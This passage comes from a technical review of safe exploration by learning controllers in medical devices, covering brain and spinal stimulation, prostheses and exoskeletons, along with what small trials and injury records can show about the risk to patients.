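| Average number of single-contact tests | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Fewest and most single-contact tests | 14 and 17 | 13 and 28 |
| Patients who also tried combinations of contacts | 4 | 6 |
| Average number of tests of all kinds | 21 | 30 |
| Average tremor score, stimulator off | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| Average tremor score, usual clinical setting | 5.6 | 6.1 |
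| Average tremor score, program's setting | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Preferred the program's setting | 2 | 3 |
| Had no preference | 5 | 3 |
| Preferred the clinical setting | 3 | 1 |

Judging by the single-contact tests, learning the limits took only 2.6 more tests per patient (17.7 versus 15.1). This probably understates the testing needed for safety, because the figure of 15.1 leaves out any testing the neurologist needed to set the limits. The difference is larger when all tests are counted, but more patients in the second phase went on to combinations of contacts, and each combination needed its own tests. The phases also used different rules for choosing the next setting. The difference of 2.6 tests therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safety on the amount of testing.

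Both averages are lower than the 25.2 tests needed by an earlier automatic system, which tried every contact in steps of 1 V in a different group of patients. In the first phase, the program's first eight tests used preset voltages (40% and 80% of the maximum on each contact), so the optimiser chose only about seven. Most of the reduction in tests may come from stopping sooner, since the program stopped after five tests in a row brought no worthwhile improvement.

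Encouragingly, the program matched in one session the benefit of settings that experts had worked out in the clinic. However, the patients and the examiner knew which setting was active during the final comparison, which could have influenced the scores and the preferences.

Two patients in the first phase had clearly worse tremor with the program's setting than with their usual one. Sarikhani and colleagues think this happened because these patients shook mostly while writing and drawing spirals, which the program never tested. As with the rats' accuracy, the program could not protect an ability that nobody measured. Brief tests can also miss side effects that take longer to appear. Each test lasted about half a minute, and the chosen setting then ran for only five minutes before the final examination.

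### Newer trials in people

Other human studies have automated parts of the same work, but in most of them the program did not have to find a safety limit. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) used Bayesian optimisation to reduce patients' stiffness instead of tremor.

Stimulators that adjust themselves have since been used long term at home. HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* reports on ADAPT-PD, a trial of stimulation that responds to a signal recorded from the patient's brain. The trial found this tolerable, effective and safe in people whose symptoms were already stable with ordinary stimulation. It was open-label and not randomized.

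ADAPT-PD is good evidence that a stimulator can keep changing its output for months without causing unacceptable harm. But it provides little evidence about safe exploration, because the stimulator responds to a brain signal rather than trying unfamiliar settings to find out what they do. UCSF has registered a trial that is closer to exploration, *Automated Daytime Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Parameter Optimization*. Its goal is to automate the choice of parameters for adaptive stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease.

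A recent chapter, *Bayesian optimization to select electrical stimulation parameters for neuromodulation*, explains that researchers want to search more widely because the approved range of settings is narrow for many conditions, and personal settings might work much better. Earlier studies provide much of the safety for a program that stays within the approved range, so searching outside that range makes safety depend far more on the program's own ability to detect danger.

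### Two patients with spinal cord injuries

In StageOpt's trial, a patient with tetraplegia completed 564 tests over ten weeks, more than any single patient in the tremor study. The patient tried to grip while an array of 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord. Sui and colleagues used the patient's preferences to judge benefit and a separate safety threshold to exclude unsafe stimulation patterns, which are often painful. StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns.

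StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, but not how strong the stimulation should be. For each electrode pattern, the team searched exhaustively over current and frequency within a narrow range. That range kept the current, the setting most directly linked to pain, away from extremes before StageOpt made any choice. The clean safety record is therefore due to both the algorithm and the narrow range, much as in the tremor trial.

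The physicians were confident that the program had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 tests. This judgement is hard to check because confirming that the remaining patterns are unsafe would mean trying them. After about 400 tests, StageOpt's patterns gave clearly better results than the physicians' best choice. By then the patient had received around seven weeks of stimulation and grip practice. Sui and colleagues' assumption that the patient does not improve over time therefore matters for the benefit as well as for safety. If the patient did improve, some of StageOpt's apparent advantage may have come from practice.

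*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* reports a trial of HdSafeBO, an algorithm with a more lenient safety test, in a paraplegic patient. The aim was to activate one leg muscle at a time through electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. Of the 504 settings tested in a month, the algorithm proposed 441, including the three rated unsafe.

Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles and stayed the same for the eighth. The selectivity index, which measures how strongly a setting activates the target muscle compared with the others, rose by about 0.10 to 0.38 for the muscles that improved. These gains are useful when weighed against the three large movements, which caused no pain or injury.

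Violations were probably rare more because clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range than because of the safety test. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm might make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The three violations are evidence about the safety of this combination of algorithm, patient and restricted range.

Comparing the unsafe counts, zero for StageOpt and three for HdSafeBO, does not show which algorithm is safer either. One patient was gripping and the other was having leg muscles activated, and the teams defined "unsafe" differently. A large leg movement might not have counted as unsafe in a trial concerned with pain. A fair comparison would require both algorithms to start from the same settings, on similar patients, with the same person judging safety.

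### What a clean record can support

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of being unsafe, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no unsafe trial in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

For 564 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of unsafe trials is 0.53%, or about one in 190. HdSafeBO had three violations in 441 proposals, an observed rate of 0.7%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.75%.

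If unsafe trials occurred at the 0.53% limit, a second patient having another 564 trials would have a 95% chance of at least one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm an unsafe trial does. A patient might accept a brief painful pulse once in ten weeks, but nobody should accept a seizure that often. To show that seizures occur in fewer than one trial in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without one.

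The trials on these patients were also not independent. StageOpt tests patterns that resemble earlier safe ones, and after it finishes expanding the safe set, it keeps testing patterns within that set. If the expansion took 350 of the 564 trials, the other 214 provide little evidence about the risk of exploring. Counting only those 350 would raise the limit to about 0.85%.

A larger problem is that all 564 trials share one spinal cord, one implant and one clinical team. If that patient happened to be unusually tolerant, every trial benefited. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation ρ between trials on the same person. A rough correction replaces the number of trials n with

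effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Even a small correlation makes a large difference when the aim is to estimate the rate for patients in general.

| Correlation between trials on the same patient | Effective number of trials | Highest rate consistent with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 564 | 0.53% |
| 0.01 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Estimating ρ requires comparing patients, so data from one patient are not enough to determine which row applies. With ρ = 0.1, doubling the number of trials on the same person from 564 to 1,128 raises the effective number only from 9.8 to 9.9.

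StageOpt's theorem applies to whole courses of learning, so the sample size for testing it is also the number of patients. With δ = 0.05, at least 19 in 20 courses should have no safety violations during the expansion stage. One course without violations is consistent with that, but an algorithm that harms half its patients would also have a 50% chance of completing its first course without harm.

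The same calculation applies to the tremor trial. Even if none of the seven patients in its second phase had a severe side effect, up to 35% of similar patients might still have one. The total of 211 tests does not lower the 35% figure, because that figure is a share of patients, not tests.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of patients would have a violation, a trial would need 59 patients in a row without one. To show that fewer than 1% would, it would need 299. A trial of 59 patients is feasible for brain stimulation, where finding a setting takes one session and about 30 tests. With a ten-week course of spinal stimulation, a single team treating one patient at a time would need more than eleven years to treat 59 patients.

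## Trials of exoskeletons and powered prostheses

In trials of leg devices, engineers have used full reinforcement learning on people because the best next adjustment depends on how the wearer is walking at that moment. The main danger is a fall. Some teams let the device learn on its wearer and stop it at preset limits. Others train the policy on existing data or a simulated body and try only the finished policy on a person.

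### Tuning a powered knee

A powered knee prosthesis has a motor that usually imitates a spring and a damper:

τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω

Here τ is the torque, θ the knee angle, ω its speed, K the stiffness, θₑ the spring's resting angle and C the damping. If K is 2 newton-metres per degree, θₑ is 5 degrees and the knee is still at 15 degrees, the motor applies 20 newton-metres to straighten it. The controller divides each stride into four phases, each with its own K, θₑ and C, which makes 12 numbers to tune. A knee that is too soft can buckle under load, and if the knee bends too little during the swing, the toe can catch on the ground.

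Prosthetists tune these numbers by watching the person walk, which can take hours. NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites ‘Tuning’ of Robotic Prosthetics* describes the first system to tune them by reinforcement learning alone, which Yue Wen and colleagues published in 2020. One able-bodied person and one amputee walked on a treadmill at a fixed speed, and the system brought the knee to a normal pattern of motion in about 300 strides, or ten minutes. Helen Huang, one of the researchers, warned that control errors in everyday use might cause stumbles and falls, and said safety still needed testing.

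The group's next method was policy iteration with constraint embedded, or PICE, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, tested on two able-bodied people and two amputees. In each phase of the stride, the state is the error in the knee's peak angle and the error in the phase's duration. Every four strides, the policy changes K, θₑ and C. It picks the change with the lowest predicted total cost, Q, where cost grows with the square of the errors. With a single error x and a single change u, the prediction has the form

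Q = ax² + 2bxu + cu²

If b is 0.5 and c is 1, the best change is u = −0.5x. With few and noisy data, the estimate of c can be negative. The curve then opens downwards, and the largest change the program is allowed to make looks best. The constraint in the method's name prevents this by requiring that Q never be negative. It keeps the value estimates sensible but does not limit what happens to the wearer.

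Under a separate safety rule, the program resets the parameters to their starting values if the peak angle in any phase differs from its target by more than 12 degrees. The starting values are random, but before the trial an experimenter checks that the person can walk with them, by watching for use of the handrail or by asking. Li and colleagues chose 12 degrees because it covers two standard deviations of normal knee motion across people. The same limit applies to every wearer and phase, and the reset comes only after the knee has already moved too far.

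Tuning was much faster when the policy had first trained on the person's own earlier data. It took 28 to 43 updates, compared with 53 to 126 from a random policy, and required about seven fewer minutes of walking on average. When the group gave one amputee a policy learned on an able-bodied man, the knee got steadily worse until the error reached the safety bound. The program reset the parameters, and the error began to climb again. This repeated until the program had revised the policy for one phase of the stride, and tuning took 72 updates, or about nine minutes. The resets stopped the error from growing further, but the amputee had to walk on a worsening knee before each one. Li and colleagues give no count of stumbles or falls.

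A fixed target doesn't suit every wearer, because people walk differently. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, instead made the prosthetic knee copy the wearer's other knee, in simulation and on two able-bodied people. This makes the target personal but doesn't show how far from it the wearer can safely move. Fatigue is another complication, so participants in *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, which combined the PICE tuner with visual feedback, walked in bouts of about two minutes, or 40 strides.

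### A commercial knee with three wearers

*Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, November 2026) describes using PICE to tune the Power Knee, a product of the Icelandic company Össur. The program could adjust only the four settings that Össur offers to prosthetists, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and by no more than 0.15 at a time. Three able-bodied men wore the knee on an adapter and walked on a five-metre walkway in an overhead safety harness. They had to stop and turn often, as patients in a clinic do.

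The starting policy came from a fourth able-bodied man. He had walked on a treadmill through 150 random changes of the settings, so most of the exploring was already done before the others began. In all four trials (one participant tried two targets), the knee reached its target pattern in 8 to 18 tuning steps, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking.

The program was due to update its policy after every 12 tuning steps, but only one trial lasted that long, so the other three used the borrowed policy unchanged. In the whole study, a policy updated on its wearer was in control for only six tuning steps, or 36 strides. The trials are good evidence that a policy can transfer between able-bodied people, but they included too little learning on the wearer to show much about how safe that learning is.

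The result also differs from the earlier transfer to an amputee, where the policy needed correction. Liu and colleagues suggest that their transfer succeeded because the participants may have walked alike, or because the policy may have captured a relation between settings and knee motion that hardly depends on the user. Amputees differ in the strength and control of the remaining limb and in how the socket fits, so only trials with amputees can show which explanation is right.

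No one fell, and the harness never had to catch anyone. But there were only three wearers, so the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would fall is 63%, by the same calculation used for the spinal stimulation trials. One participant stumbled early in both of his trials. The error in his peak knee angle while standing on the prosthesis rose to about 7 degrees in one trial and 14 degrees in the other, then came back down within one tuning step.

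These stumbles show that keeping the knee angle within limits does not always prevent a stumble. Liu and colleagues had restricted that peak to between 4 and 30 degrees, the range they considered safe for walking, and used the range to choose targets and scale the errors. The targets in the two trials were 12 and 8 degrees, so the knee peaked at about 19 and 22 degrees during the stumbles, well inside the range. The 12-degree rule of Li and colleagues would have reset the knee after the larger error but not the smaller one. The program also averages its measurements over four strides, which hides part of the problem. If the knee bends 28 degrees too far on one stride and moves normally on the other three, the average error is only 7 degrees.

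A range that suits most people can also be too wide for a particular wearer. For a swing target of 63 degrees, the 12-degree rule would allow a peak as low as 51. When Liu and colleagues set a target of 50 degrees, the wearer's swing became much more variable. They suspect he felt his toe was passing too close to the ground.

### Learning in a soft exosuit

A soft exosuit assists walking with flexible materials instead of a rigid frame. It is comfortable but hard to model, and its actuators respond with a delay. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Physical Robot Device for Assisted Human Walking*, Zhong, Yumbla and colleagues (2025) therefore used a two-stage method to train the controller on people, without a simulator.

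1. A policy learns to imitate expert actions from recordings of people walking without assistance.
2. The policy goes into the suit and adapts online to the new wearer by actor-critic learning.

In actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second function that predicts the total cost still to come. After each step, the critic compares its prediction with what happened:

δ = c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

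Here c is the cost of the step, Q(s, a) the old prediction, Q(s′, a′) the prediction for the next step and γ the discount factor. Suppose the old prediction is 10, the cost of the step is 3, the next prediction is 10 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so δ is 12 − 10 = 2 and the critic raises its prediction. The actor then shifts towards actions with a lower predicted cost.

Starting with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations spares the wearer the nearly random actions of an untrained one. But the demonstrations contain no assisted walking, so the program has to learn how a person reacts to the suit's pull while the person is wearing it.

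In *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Physical Robot Device for Assisted Human Walking*, Zhong and colleagues report success with all five participants and say they did not select which results to present. According to the lay summary, the suit reduced walking effort and adapted safely to different people. The abstract describes the control as safe but does not give the number of stumbles, reports of pain or stopped sessions, or mention any safety limit that the program had to learn.

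Zhong and colleagues list three theoretical properties, which they call "qualitative performance guarantees": the learning converges (its estimates settle), the system is dynamically stable (it settles after a disturbance), and the solution is optimal (the policy approaches the lowest cost). These guarantees do not include a maximum force on the leg or a probability of falling.

### What a stability proof covers

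A related theorem for the powered knee shows how such a proof works. Jennie Si, who worked on the exosuit, also co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning Control of Robotic Knee with Human in the Loop* (2020). Let Qₖ be the total cost from update k onwards under a given policy, and Uₖ the cost of that update alone. Then

Qₖ − Qₖ₊₁ = Uₖ

Uₖ is positive whenever the knee is off its target, so the remaining total falls at every update and the error approaches zero. The paper proves that every policy the learner produces has this property if the starting policy has it.

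The error can still grow temporarily. If the costs of successive updates are 1, 3, 1 and 0, the total cost from each update onward is 5, 4, 1 and 0. The total falls every time, as the theorem requires, even though the cost triples at the second update. If a cost of 3 means a buckling knee, the wearer may fall while the system is mathematically stable. The paper therefore adds separate constraints on knee angle and speed, and its claim that users are "practically stable" depends partly on them.

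The condition on the starting policy is also hard to meet. The theorem requires a policy that already removes the error for the particular person wearing the device, and nobody can confirm that before the person has walked with it. The paper suggests that manufacturers or technicians can supply settings that already work for the person, but settings that merely permit walking don't meet the condition. A knee that stays 5 degrees off target forever may be comfortable to walk on, but its total cost would be infinite.

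### A hip exoskeleton and an imitation deficit

Zhang et al. (2022), in *Imposing Healthy Hip Motion Pattern and Range by Exoskeleton Control*, used a method similar to PICE to widen the hip's range of motion. The program tuned three parameters for bending the hip and three for straightening it. Three unimpaired people walked on a treadmill while wearing a compression sleeve that restricted the hip to imitate a movement disorder. The range of motion increased in all three.

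Testing on a sleeve puts no patient at risk and is a reasonable way to find out whether the controller can overcome resistance, but it is much less useful for testing safety. After a stroke, a stiff muscle may resist more strongly when stretched quickly, and it may hurt. The program was rewarded for moving the hip further, so on a patient it would push towards the limit that matters most. The abstract mentions neither a limit on that movement nor any pain.

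*Toward Task-Independent Optimal Adaptive Control of a Hip Exoskeleton*, a later paper by the same group (Zhang et al.), stresses how much people with stroke differ from one another. It also notes that clinicians usually tune such devices by eye, without stating their criteria. A hand-set limit is therefore hard to copy from clinical practice, because the clinician may never have written it down.

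### Learning from data collected beforehand

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed data set and takes no new actions during training. Sang, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Rehabilitation*, applied it to exoskeletons that guide the legs along a walking pattern. Their best method, TD3+BC, chooses the action u that maximises

λQ(s, u) − (u − a)²

where Q is now the predicted reward, a is the action in the data for the same state, and λ sets how far the policy may depart from it. Suppose the data contain a torque of 10 newton-metres and λQ rises by 2 for every extra newton-metre. The policy then chooses 11. If λQ rises by 8, it chooses 14. The squared term matters because predictions for torques far from the data are guesses, and a learner that maximises guesses tends to pick the most overoptimistic one.

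The resulting policy followed the walking pattern more closely than the online method Sang and colleagues compared it with. However, they generated the data set with online reinforcement learning rather than collecting it in a clinic, so a learner still had to explore before the offline training began. The abstract reports tracking accuracy but no trial on wearers.

If the data came from clinical recordings, the exploration would have happened during ordinary treatment. A policy that stays close to the recorded actions would then be about as safe as the clinicians were, provided the new wearer resembles the recorded patients. A torque of 10 newton-metres may have been harmless for all of those patients but still be too much for someone with a healing hip. TD3+BC cannot detect this, because its squared term measures how far an action is from the recorded actions, not how the wearer's body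 differs from the patients' bodies.

### Training on a simulated body

Luo and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained an exoskeleton controller on a simulated body instead of on people. They trained three neural networks together to produce the simulated person's movement, the muscle activity behind it and the exoskeleton's assistance. They then put the finished controller straight onto a real hip exoskeleton, where it cut the energy that able-bodied people used for walking by 24.3%. This is impressive evidence that a policy can transfer from simulation to people without tuning on the wearer. However, energy use doesn't measure pain or the risk of falling, and weak or spastic muscles would respond differently from the healthy ones in the trial.

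Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, took a similar approach with an elbow exoskeleton for nine tasks, such as gestures and lifting. They simulated each task at three levels of assistance and three body weights (60, 70 and 80 kg), training a separate policy for each of the 81 combinations. They then trained a single network on the combined data to predict the elbow's movement and how stiffly the exoskeleton should hold it. In early physical tests, the device reduced the energy needed to carry loads compared with standard control methods.

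Because a network can change its output abruptly, Ma and colleagues added a limit for real use. If the stiffness K rises while the elbow is away from its target angle, the change adds energy to the arm, much as if someone had swapped in a stronger spring that was already stretched. At 0.2 radians from the target, raising K from 20 to 40 newton-metres per radian adds ½ × 20 × 0.2² = 0.4 joules. The controller therefore enforces

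dK/dt ≤ 2(D/M)K

where D and M are the damping and inertia that the designers want the wearer to feel. If D/M is 1 per second, the stiffness can double in 0.35 seconds at the fastest. It may fall instantly, because a softer spring adds no energy.

The proof shows that the elbow settles at its target. The limit is more useful than a tuned penalty because the controller enforces it on every network output. But the formula does not account for the wearer's tolerance. It restricts how quickly stiffness can increase but not how high it can get, and it allows stiffness to drop suddenly while the wearer is holding a heavy box.

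Liu and colleagues write that recent learned controllers for leg prostheses, including ones trained in simulation, still need customising for each user before they bring clinical benefits. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) aims to move part of this customisation into simulation.

### Repairing a trained network

An engineer can also correct a network after training, before anyone walks with it. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) did this for a powered ankle in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*. They recorded a healthy person walking without a prosthesis and trained a network to predict the ankle angle from the motion of the thigh and shin. Some of its predictions broke the limits they had set.

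The repair changes the weights of one layer. It looks for new weights that minimise

Σₙ (yₙ − tₙ)² + δ

where yₙ is the network's output for sample n, tₙ is the original target and δ is the largest change to any weight. The new outputs must obey the limit on every sample where the engineer imposes it. Each unit in the network is either on or off for a given input, so the solver has to search over combinations of on and off as well as over the weights. For the ankle this took minutes, but for larger layers it took up to ten hours.

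Majd and colleagues tested three kinds of limit. The ankle angle had to stay within a range, could change only by a limited amount between time steps, and had to avoid certain values when the thigh was in a certain position. A doctor might want the third kind to protect a joint at risk of arthritis. The researchers repaired the network with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others. The table gives the share of previously unsafe outputs that each method corrected.

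| Limit | Repair | Training again from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the ankle angle | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Change between time steps | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Forbidden combination of ankle and thigh | 93% | 76% | 72% |

Repair has a clear advantage only for the combined limit. The other two can be enforced more simply, by a line of code that cuts off any output beyond a fixed range or rate. This works for every input, whereas the theorem for repair covers only the samples that the engineer included. Majd and colleagues also describe an extension in which a verification program searches for inputs that still break the limit and returns them for another repair. If the search eventually finds none, the guarantee covers the whole range of inputs, but the procedure may not end.

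The person who had supplied the training data then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, using an adapter. The outputs stayed between −14 and 24 degrees and changed no faster than allowed. The weight and position of the device made the gait slower and less even than in the training data, so the test included some unfamiliar inputs, though not a new wearer. The angle limits were partly meant to keep the ankle mechanism from hitting its stops and breaking, and a person's joints may need tighter limits.

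### Scoring and restraining exploration

Weiske and Jäkel (2023), in *Robust and Cheap Safety Measure for Exoskeletal Learning Control*, object that the methods with strong guarantees need a lot of computing power, which adds weight and cost to something a person has to wear. They propose a cheap running score called EUPAC. It is based on a theoretical standard that limits the number of errors of every size at once:

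P( Nτ ≤ F(1/τ) for every τ > 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here Nτ is the number of errors larger than τ, and F is the number allowed, which shrinks as τ grows. Suppose F is 6/τ, with τ in degrees, and a joint has passed its limit three times, by 1, 3 and 6 degrees. This record meets the rule. If the largest error had been 8 degrees, the record would break the rule, because at τ = 7 there would be one error and F would be 6/7, which is less than one.

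EUPAC uses recent errors to estimate how likely the learner is to meet this standard. Weiske and Jäkel tested it on simulated pendulums with one to three joints, a rough model of a leg. For staying within the joint limits, learners with a safety filter scored 78% on average and learners without one scored 33%. The standard deviations were 39 and 47 percentage points, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a learner is safe. The score falls as soon as errors get worse and recovers only after several better results, so it errs toward caution, as a warning signal should. The fastest version of the calculation took 2 milliseconds, within the simulation's 10-millisecond time step.

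The joint limits came from biomechanical data, so EUPAC measures how well a learner stays within known limits. It did not intervene in these tests, but Weiske and Jäkel suggest feeding its score back into the learning as a next step.

In *Neuromechanical Model-free Epistemic Risk Guided Exploration (NeuroMERGE) for Safe Autonomy*, Baskaran, Basyal and colleagues (2024) restrained the learner while it explored. Their algorithm estimates the wearer's neuromechanical impedance, which is how strongly the limb resists movement, and uses it to adjust the balance between trying new actions and using those that already work. They tested it on a simulated cart and pole, then with three people wearing a soft hand exoskeleton. They report that it converged safely to stable control.

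Adapting the amount of exploration to the body is a good idea, because a hand that stiffens may be in pain or about to cramp. But stiffness is an indirect sign of harm. A hand without sensation might not resist a movement that is damaging it, and a healthy person may stiffen to help with the task. To turn the measurement into a safety limit, someone would still have to find out how much resistance indicates harm for that wearer.

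### Who set the limits

None of these studies reports that its device learned an unknown safety limit on a wearer. The table compares seven of the trials on people.

| Trial | Wearers | Safety limit | Falls, pain or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC State, knee | One able-bodied, one amputee | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
| Li and colleagues, knee | Two able-bodied, two amputees | Set by hand, 12 degrees either side of the target | Resets, but no count of falls |
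| Zhang et al., hip | Three unimpaired | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
| Majd and colleagues, ankle | One able-bodied | Set by hand, ankle angle and rate of change | No count |
| Baskaran and colleagues, hand | Three | Exploration adjusted to measured impedance | Described as safe, no count in the abstract |
| Zhong and colleagues, exosuit | Five | Not given in the abstract | Described as safe, no count in the abstract |
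| Liu and colleagues, commercial knee | Three able-bodied | Set by hand, ranges for settings and targets | Stumbles in two trials, no falls |

Only the two early knee trials in the table included amputees, with at most three between them. *ROIAL* came closer to learning a limit because it learned from wearers' labels which gaits to avoid, but it used a method related to Bayesian optimisation rather than full reinforcement learning.

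Fixed limits were a sensible choice for these trials. A sensor can measure the knee angle on every stride to check it against a limit, and a team testing whether a tuner works at all has good reason not to let it search for the point at which people fall. However, the limits describe the motion of the device, and the stumbles on the commercial knee happened while the knee was moving within them.

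A program could also learn a personal limit from stumbles like those. A walkway with an overhead harness is probably the best place to collect them, because the harness lets the wearer recover from a fall. An observer or a motion sensor would have to label each stumble, since stumbles don't show up in the averaged knee angle. The learned limit might still be too loose for the street, because people may walk more boldly when they know a harness will catch them.

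## Injury records and the rules for devices that keep learning

A trial with three wearers in a harness cannot show which injuries a device causes over months of use. Reviews of gait robots, exoskeletons and implanted stimulators cover far more people, and show that skin damage and pain are common while falls and fractures are rare. But they provide no direct evidence about exploration, because none of the injuries they describe came from a controller known to be trying new actions.

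### Skin, joints and bones

Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, reviewed injuries from stationary gait robots, which support the patient in a harness and move the legs through a walking pattern. The 50 studies they reviewed had 985 participants. Between 8 and 13% of the participants had an adverse event, meaning an unwanted effect on their health, and the studies recorded more than 169 events in total.

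| Kind of harm | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and soft tissue | More than 96 | Redness, open sores, bruises, discomfort from the harness |
| Muscles, joints and bones | 40 | Knee pain, muscle pain, one fracture |
| Circulation | 21 | Sudden changes in blood pressure, giddiness |
| Other or not described | 12 | Headache, fear of the robot |

Three events were severe: a broken shin bone, an open skin wound and a tendon injury. The original papers gave too little detail to judge the severity of another 43.

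The fracture would have been very hard for a learning program to prevent. The patient, who had an incomplete spinal cord injury, had trained for 18 half-hour sessions and complained of knee pain at the start of the 19th. The clinicians reported no unusual event. A later scan found low bone density, but not low enough to exclude the patient from training. A program would have had to identify the cause among nearly four weeks of ordinary steps, and no sensor on the robot measures bone strength.

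None of the 14 healthy participants in the review had an adverse event, but they trained for only one day, so this is weak evidence that healthy people are safer. Still, patients often have thinner bones, poorer circulation or less feeling in their skin, so the able-bodied wearers in most trials of learning devices were probably at lower risk than the intended users.

### Faults, fit and control

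Most of the injuries with a stated cause came from how the robot was attached to the body, though only about half of the reports gave a cause. Bessler and colleagues attribute more than 50 events to the harness and more than 42 to cuffs and straps. If the robot's knee joint doesn't line up with the patient's, the cuff slides and rubs as the leg bends.

Some harm comes from the exercise itself. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a later review that builds on the same data, leaves sudden changes in blood pressure out of its analysis of mechanical hazards because it attributes them mostly to physical activity.

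Injuries from faulty control are harder to find. Of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, only one reported falls. Two of its patients fell while starting to walk with crutches, and a third fell while moving from sitting to standing, which that study attributed to programming errors. The review also lists a case of severe knee hyperextension, but it is unclear from the summary whether the controller, the fit or the patient's muscles caused it.

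Records of implanted stimulators have the same problem. *Long-Term Effects of Spinal Cord Stimulation Combined with a Physiotherapist-Led Exercise Programme* followed 35 people with chronic pain, 32 of whom reported a total of 84 adverse events. The researchers linked 31 of the events to the stimulation treatment. Of these, six were hardware faults or shifts, ten were "undesirable stimulation", and most of the rest were pain around the implant or the incision. Undesirable stimulation is the category that best matches a badly chosen setting, but an electrode that has moved could also cause it.

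Future injury records are unlikely to identify exploration as a cause because of the categories in use. According to *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists nine risks of exoskeletons, including falls, skin injuries, burns, use errors and malfunctions that cause unintended movement. A controller that tries a longer step and makes its wearer fall has not malfunctioned, because it was doing what its designers intended, so the report would probably describe only a fall. To learn how much harm exploration does, investigators would need the controller's log for the minutes before each injury, with the experimental actions marked.

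The controller can also contribute to injuries that seem to come from poor fit. Raising the assisting torque makes the cuff press harder, so an injury recorded as a strap problem may have started with a torque increase. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that adverse events were most common when people first wore a device and after the training became more intense. A learning controller would do most of its exploring in these same periods, which is a reason for caution, although the studies did not compare learning controllers with fixed ones.

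### Counting injuries

The number of reported injuries depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. Bessler and colleagues' review found 259 events per 100 people on the LokoHelp and 3 per 100 on the Gait Trainer, yet the LokoHelp events were the mildest on average. This is probably because its two studies recorded every complaint about the harness, while other teams reported only what interrupted the training. Many teams don't report on safety at all. Only 36 of the 87 studies of wearable exoskeletons gave any information on adverse effects, and *Effectiveness of powered exoskeleton use on gait in individuals with cerebral palsy* found that 7 of 13 studies had measured safety.

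Event rates also depend on whether they are calculated per session or per person. In *Safety & efficacy of a robotic hip exoskeleton on outpatient stroke rehabilitation*, 41 people completed 738 sessions, and the device possibly caused six events, including one fall. That is 0.8% of sessions but could be up to 15% of the people, and someone deciding whether to enrol needs the per-person figure.

People with paralysis often have health problems even when they don't use a robot, so adverse event counts are more informative with a comparison group. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton, reported 81 adverse events, of which assessors linked only 8 to the device. A later crossover trial, *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, recorded 17 events in 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31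 in 100 sessions with ordinary leg braces.

The largest comparison is *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*. After randomisation, 15.4% of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group had a serious adverse event, compared with 16.9% of the 83 who had standard care. With groups of this size, the true difference could be about ten percentage points in either direction. There were eleven fractures, and the researchers linked two to the exoskeleton. Both happened during a participant's first standing and stepping, without a fall, but may have been older, undiagnosed heel fractures. After the team added foot X-rays to its screening, no further device-related fractures occurred. For this kind of harm, screening worked better than anything a controller could have learned from the person's steps.

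National databases include rarer injuries but cannot be used to calculate injury rates. The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of harm from medical devices. *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices* explains that many complications go unreported and that the FDA advises against using the database to estimate how often they happen. MAUDE also does not count the people who used a device without trouble.

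A trial large enough to detect extra harm from exploration would be much bigger than any trial of a learning device so far. Suppose a fixed controller causes an event in 0.81% of sessions, as in the hip exoskeleton study, and a learning controller doubles the rate. Researchers would need about 2,900 sessions with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 18 sessions per person, that is roughly 160 people in each group, and more if some people are more prone to injury than others.

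### Limits on force and current

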